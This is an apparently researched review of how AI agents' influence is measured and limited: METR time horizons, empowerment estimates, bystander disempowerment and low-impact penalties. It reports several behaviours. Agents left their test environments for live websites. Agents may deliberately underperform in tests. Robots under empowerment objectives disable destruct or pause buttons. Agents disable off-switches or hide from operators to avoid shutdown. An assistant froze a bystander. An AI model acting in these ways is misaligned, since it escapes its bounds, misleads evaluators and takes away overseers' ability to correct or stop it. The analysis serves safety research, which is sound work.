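Most current tests of AI agents measure attainment, meaning whether the agent reaches a set goal in a set environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, scores how far an agent gets towards a target in simulated computer networks. The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit that measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to an agent's results to give its probability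 of success at each task length. The 50% "time horizon" is the task length at which this probability is one half, not the number of steps over which influence lasts.

In METR's original chart, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every four months, until the tests became too easy. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its latest results, published on 20 November 2026, are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models were weaker at the tasks requiring judgement.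 When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

The exact figures depend on the choice of tasks and on the human completion times. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis it tests. The horizons are much less certain than the doubling time. Accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

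Equal proportional increases in task length aren't equally hard for AI systems to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

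In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google that suggest much shorter time horizons on real research work, and slower growth than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. These are good reasons not to treat a time horizon as a forecast of what agents will do in an office. But results from everyday work don't show the most an agent could do either, which is what matters for a dangerous task.

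Attainment tests are useful for measuring whether an agent can complete tasks of a given kind and difficulty. They reveal little about how much the agent could change outside those tasks. A task's length also doesn't reflect its consequences, since an expert might need five minutes to delete a hospital's records and all day to tidy a spreadsheet.

### Effects outside the description

EELMA's estimates cover only effects that appear in its observations, which in WebArena are text versions of the browser page. The estimates count a new error message on that page, but they miss the effect if an agent posts a message that persuades somebody to reveal a password the next day. Evaluators could catch more effects by also recording the state of files, accounts and servers.

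Both measures can also miss delayed effects. EELMA gives less weight to later steps and excludes anything that happens after the log ends, and the satisfaction floor covers only a fixed stretch of interaction. An agent that schedules a program to run in a month could have a large effect that neither measure detects.

### Actions nobody intended

An evaluator can also underestimate an agent's influence by assuming that it can take only the intended actions. In Song and colleagues' Reddit tasks, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 attempts, mostly for the real Reddit website. Leaving raised its score without helping it finish its tasks. The score was therefore misleading as a measure of capability, but more informative as a measure of influence, because the agent could reach the outside world.

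The escape took no special skill, since the agents' list of permitted actions included going to any web address. In 2026 several other agents under test also reached live systems that their evaluators had thought were closed off. In each case, an estimate of influence based on the actions evaluators meant to allow would have been too low. Evaluators have to check that the network blocks everything else before they rely on such an estimate.

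### Showing that influence is small

To show that an agent is safe because it can do little, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the agent's influence. Effective empowerment doesn't provide one, because it reflects only what the agent happened to do.

When an agent has very few possible outputs, though, an upper limit is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent can only choose one of four approved replies, and it sends at most 50 a day at fixed times. It can then send at most 50 × log₂ 4 = 100 bits a day, whichever model runs it. Evaluators can already calculate this limit, which measures how much any controller could choose from the agent's position. The limit is useful only for narrow channels, because a single page of free text allows thousands of bits. It also doesn't show how much each choice matters.

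### Agents that don't show what they can do

Both time horizons and effective empowerment depend on how the agent behaves during the test. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment in their grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, with the model and grid unchanged. An evaluator who had tried only the prompt without that instruction would have concluded that the agent had almost no influence.

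An agent that deliberately performed badly could produce the same result, and more data from the same test wouldn't correct it. Evaluators can try other prompts, tools and training to bring out hidden abilities, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. The limit of 100 bits a day doesn't have this weakness, because it depends only on the replies the agent can send.

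## What happens when an AI is trained to raise or limit such a measure?

Training an AI to raise or limit a measure of influence tends to reveal what the measure leaves out. An assistant trained to increase one person's empowerment may reduce someone else's, and an agent penalized for its impact may still do damage that the penalty doesn't cover.

### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants can still help by giving them more options. If it unlocks a door, for instance, the person can go through or stay where they are. In 2020 Du and colleagues built assistants on this principle and called the approach assistance via empowerment. Heitzig and Potham explain that because channel capacity is hard to compute, Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the states a person would reach by acting at random.

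Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose a person in a corridor can reach either of two squares ten steps apart. If both are equally likely, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If the person can instead reach any of ten neighbouring squares with equal probability, the variance is only 8.25 but the empowerment is 3.3 bits. An assistant trained to increase variance would choose the two distant squares.

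In 2024 Myers and colleagues instead estimated empowerment using contrastive learning, a matching task similar to EELMA's. Their assistant doesn't have to infer the person's reward function either. Ellis and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2025.

### When a bystander loses influence

Most of this research pairs one assistant with one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so the rest of the team finds it harder to meet.

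Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's influence by the mutual information between the bystander's actions and the state a few steps later, added up over an episode. The assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They prove that this happens if the assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the random assistant does, and if the bystander's resulting losses outweigh its gains elsewhere. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it does show what to look for. A typical case is a bottleneck, such as a narrow passage, that the assistant can close to the user's benefit.

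Yang and colleagues then generated 400 layouts of a 5×5 grid. The user and the bystander walk to goals, and boxes can block their way. Each goal reappears elsewhere once reached. The assistant learned either to raise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach the goal it inferred. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
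|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the runs the researchers examined, the goal-based assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-based assistant had less reason to do this, because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moves at random. It harmed the bystander in other ways. One empowerment-based assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there.

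If an assistant's effect on the bystander were a matter of chance, the bystander would do worse than with the random assistant in about half of the layouts, and only the 96% is far above that. The layouts also aren't neutral, because the generator starts the user nearly surrounded by boxes. The estimate of influence assumes that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random for the next few steps, so it misses any influence the bystander loses because the trained assistant would block them. The experiment shows that a helpful assistant can disempower a bystander and that the choice of objective matters a lot when the assistant is powerful, but not how common the problem would be outside these grids.

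In 106 of 110 further layouts, an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The obvious remedy is to train the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. In those 106 layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference otherwise, but the user earned less reward. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, and someone has to decide how much each person counts.

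### Sharing power among many people

Heitzig and Potham build that decision into their objective. It starts from individual power, which combines a person's chances of attaining many possible goals, given their habits and mistakes. If I_h is the individual power of person h, the group's power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I_h)

where ξ is a positive number. A person with little power adds a large term to the sum, while one with enormous power adds almost nothing. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits while the other rises to 10, P is slightly below 0. No increase in one person's power, however large, can make up for the loss of the other's last choice. With ξ = 2, the same protection holds even if three other people gain.

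The robot combines P over future times and possible outcomes, again giving extra weight to low values. It then favours actions that lead to a higher total, but doesn't always choose the one with the highest total, in case the measure is wrong.

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham tried an earlier version in a small gridworld, where a locked door stood between a person and the place they wanted to reach. The robot was not told which place that was, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The revised paper of August 2026 has no experiments and derives the robot's behaviour in simple models.

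In one of these models, the robot asks for confirmation. A person wants either A or B, gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value of success with every step of delay. If the robot obeys the first command, the person's capability for either goal is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89. If it asks once for confirmation, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, the capability rises to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the delay. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, since empowerment does not account for mistakes.

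The objective also limits how many options the robot offers, but the limit is surprisingly high. Suppose a person picks the option they want 20 times as often as any particular wrong one. They succeed 83% of the time with five options and 53% of the time with 19. With the reliability exponent ζ set to 2, individual power is 1.8 bits with five options and peaks at 2.4 bits with 19. The robot would therefore tend to offer 19 options, even though the person would pick a wrong one almost half the time.

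More worryingly, Heitzig and Potham find that the robot will usually disable a button that destroys it, because the person would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless it expects people to use the button too often. In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the robot allows pausing only if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11.

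However, their calculation raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the objective raises 2 to minus the number of bits. Under the objective's formula, with its inequality exponents set to 1, each lost bit doubles the penalty for a step. A working pause button gives the person 1 more bit, which halves the penalty while the robot is active. But a paused step has 512 times the penalty of an active step without the button. The robot would therefore allow pausing only if the chance of being paused were below about 1 in 1,000.

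Heitzig and Potham leave open whether it is undesirable for the robot to resist being paused, because it resists only when this increases people's total power. But the robot estimates that total using its own model, and people need a pause button most when the model is wrong. A robot that greatly overestimated its own usefulness would have a strong reason to disable the button.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge several other problems. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if doing so helped those people attain more goals, and it might gain more power for itself than it gives to others. Its model of the world could also drift into "wishful thinking", in which people seem more capable than they are. They call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, and for tests with real people in large environments.

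### Penalising changes to the world

The opposite approach lets an AI pursue an ordinary goal but penalises it for changing too much along the way. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the objective as

U = u − μR

where u is success at the task, R is impact and μ determines how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on u so that no amount of success can outweigh a very large impact. To define impact, they compare the world with one in which the AI never came on, for example because a fault in a wire blocked the start signal.

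One version of R describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of all these facts. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing many of these facts.

But this formula barely responds to such disturbances. Suppose the facts are the results of 100 fair coin tosses, and the AI secretly fixes 50 of them. Each combination still possible now has a probability of 2^(−50) instead of 2^(−100), so R is only about 10^(−15). Adding up the differences over all combinations would work better, because fixing even one coin would then make R large. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the formula are possible.

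Choosing μ is hard too. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe value, since even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of other AI systems.

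Researchers have also looked for ways to let low-impact AIs produce one particular large effect. Suppose a laser has to deflect an asteroid, and two AIs each calculate one of the coordinates for aiming it. Each AI is designed to limit only the impact it would have if the other were off. In that case the laser would miss anyway, so supplying the right coordinate counts as low impact. When both AIs are on, their coordinates together let the laser deflect the asteroid and save the Earth. This fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

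### Preserving what the agent could do

Amodei and colleagues (2016) considered another option, penalising the agent's own empowerment. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, object that empowerment depends too much on how actions are encoded. For example, a limit on what an agent can change in ten actions means little if one action can be either a keystroke or a whole program.

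Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), instead penalises the agent for every state of the world that becomes harder to reach than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, while moving a chair incurs little penalty because the agent can move it back. The method gives all states equal weight unless somebody assigns different weights. It also requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other, which is a trillion pairs for a world with a million states.

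Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Let Q_i(s,a) be the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

penalty(s,a) = Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

score(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · penalty(s,a) / Σ Q_i(s,∅)

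Here R is the reward for the real task and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, for which it could collect 10, 6 and 4 points after doing nothing. A shortcut earns 1 point for the real task but breaks a vase and changes the three figures to 10, 0 and 5. The changes add up to a penalty of 0 + 6 + 1 = 7. Dividing this by 20, the sum of the original figures, and multiplying by λ = 0.67 gives 0.23, so the shortcut scores 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. A move that earned the same point but changed the three figures by a total of only 1 would score 0.97.

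The gain on the third goal counts against the robot as much as an equal loss would. Turner and colleagues chose this rule because they want agents to accept correction. An agent that hid from its operators to avoid shutdown would increase its ability to pursue most goals, so a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage hiding.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate gets stuck permanently. Using five random reward functions as auxiliary goals was enough to make the agent avoid this. Turner says on the podcast AXRP that later work in larger environments needed only one. He explains informally that an agent able to pursue one goal tends to be able to pursue others. A robot that has destroyed itself, for instance, can't pursue any goal.

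### What counts as doing nothing?

Comparing each action with a single step of inaction can miss delayed effects. Suppose the operators will shut an agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 point per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1 point, although the agent would have lost about 250 points if it had been shut down. Turner and colleagues' simplest agent failed this test. They suggest using a model of the world to compare the results of acting and doing nothing several steps later.

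Krakovna and colleagues found another problem, which the AXRP interview discusses. A robot opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase inside unless the robot closes the door. Closing the door counts as an impact because it changes what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. The robot is therefore penalized for preventing damage that it would otherwise have caused.

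Comparing the world with one in which the robot had never acted would solve this, but would also give the robot a reason to undo its own good work. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines a robot that cures cancer and then kills as many people as the cancer would have killed. Turner says he doesn't know of a clean way to avoid both problems.

Inaction can be dangerous. If a self-driving car stops steering, it may leave the road and crash, and a penalty measured against inaction then won't discourage the agent from causing the same crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* proposes following the road as a better default, but concedes that such defaults are hard to define in general.

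Filan also points out that a broken vase matters because people can no longer use it, whereas the penalty measures what the robot can still do. Turner replies that people's losses are limited as long as they can correct the robot and it can still do what they want. He admits that the robot's abilities don't always match people's, but says it is much harder to specify what a person can do.

The original method has no principled rule for choosing λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ as results come in, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This works for mistakes that people can tolerate occasionally, but not for a disaster that can happen only once.

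Even a well-chosen setting helps only if people use it. In the AXRP interview, Turner imagines an AI with a knob that controls how much impact it may have. He expects competing companies to keep turning the knob up a little until somebody sets it too high. This is one reason he has become less hopeful about this approach for very powerful systems.

### Does a universal agent seek empowerment anyway?

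In all of this work, designers add the measure of influence to the objective. But Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a sufficiently general learning agent would come to maximise a form of empowerment as it learned. If so, agents would have a second reason to seek power, besides the usual one that power helps them collect reward.

Their agent is based on Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of planning through every possible future. Earlier work shows that its performance approaches AIXI's if it gives the true environment some probability from the start and can represent a wide enough range of policies. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to its objective that penalises the divergence between the optimal policy π* and ζ, the agent's prediction of its own actions. They then derive

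variational empowerment = empowerment − D(π*‖ζ)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the steps ahead. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero, and they conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

This doesn't mean the agent gains influence. Variational empowerment is a lower bound on empowerment, and the bound can get closer to the true value while that value stays the same or falls. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for permanently locking itself in a cell. As it learns, it gets better at predicting its own actions, so D goes to zero. The equation still holds, but the agent has also learned to enter the cell, where its empowerment is zero.

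The derivation also treats two different predictions as the same. Variational empowerment needs a decoder that works out past actions from their results, while Self-AIXI forecasts its next action from what has happened so far.

To illustrate power-seeking, Hayashi and Takahashi describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which gives it more control. An agent that seeks empowerment will by definition prefer that region, so designers who add an empowerment bonus should expect this preference. The equation gives no reason to expect it in an agent rewarded only for something else, unless control helps the agent collect that reward.
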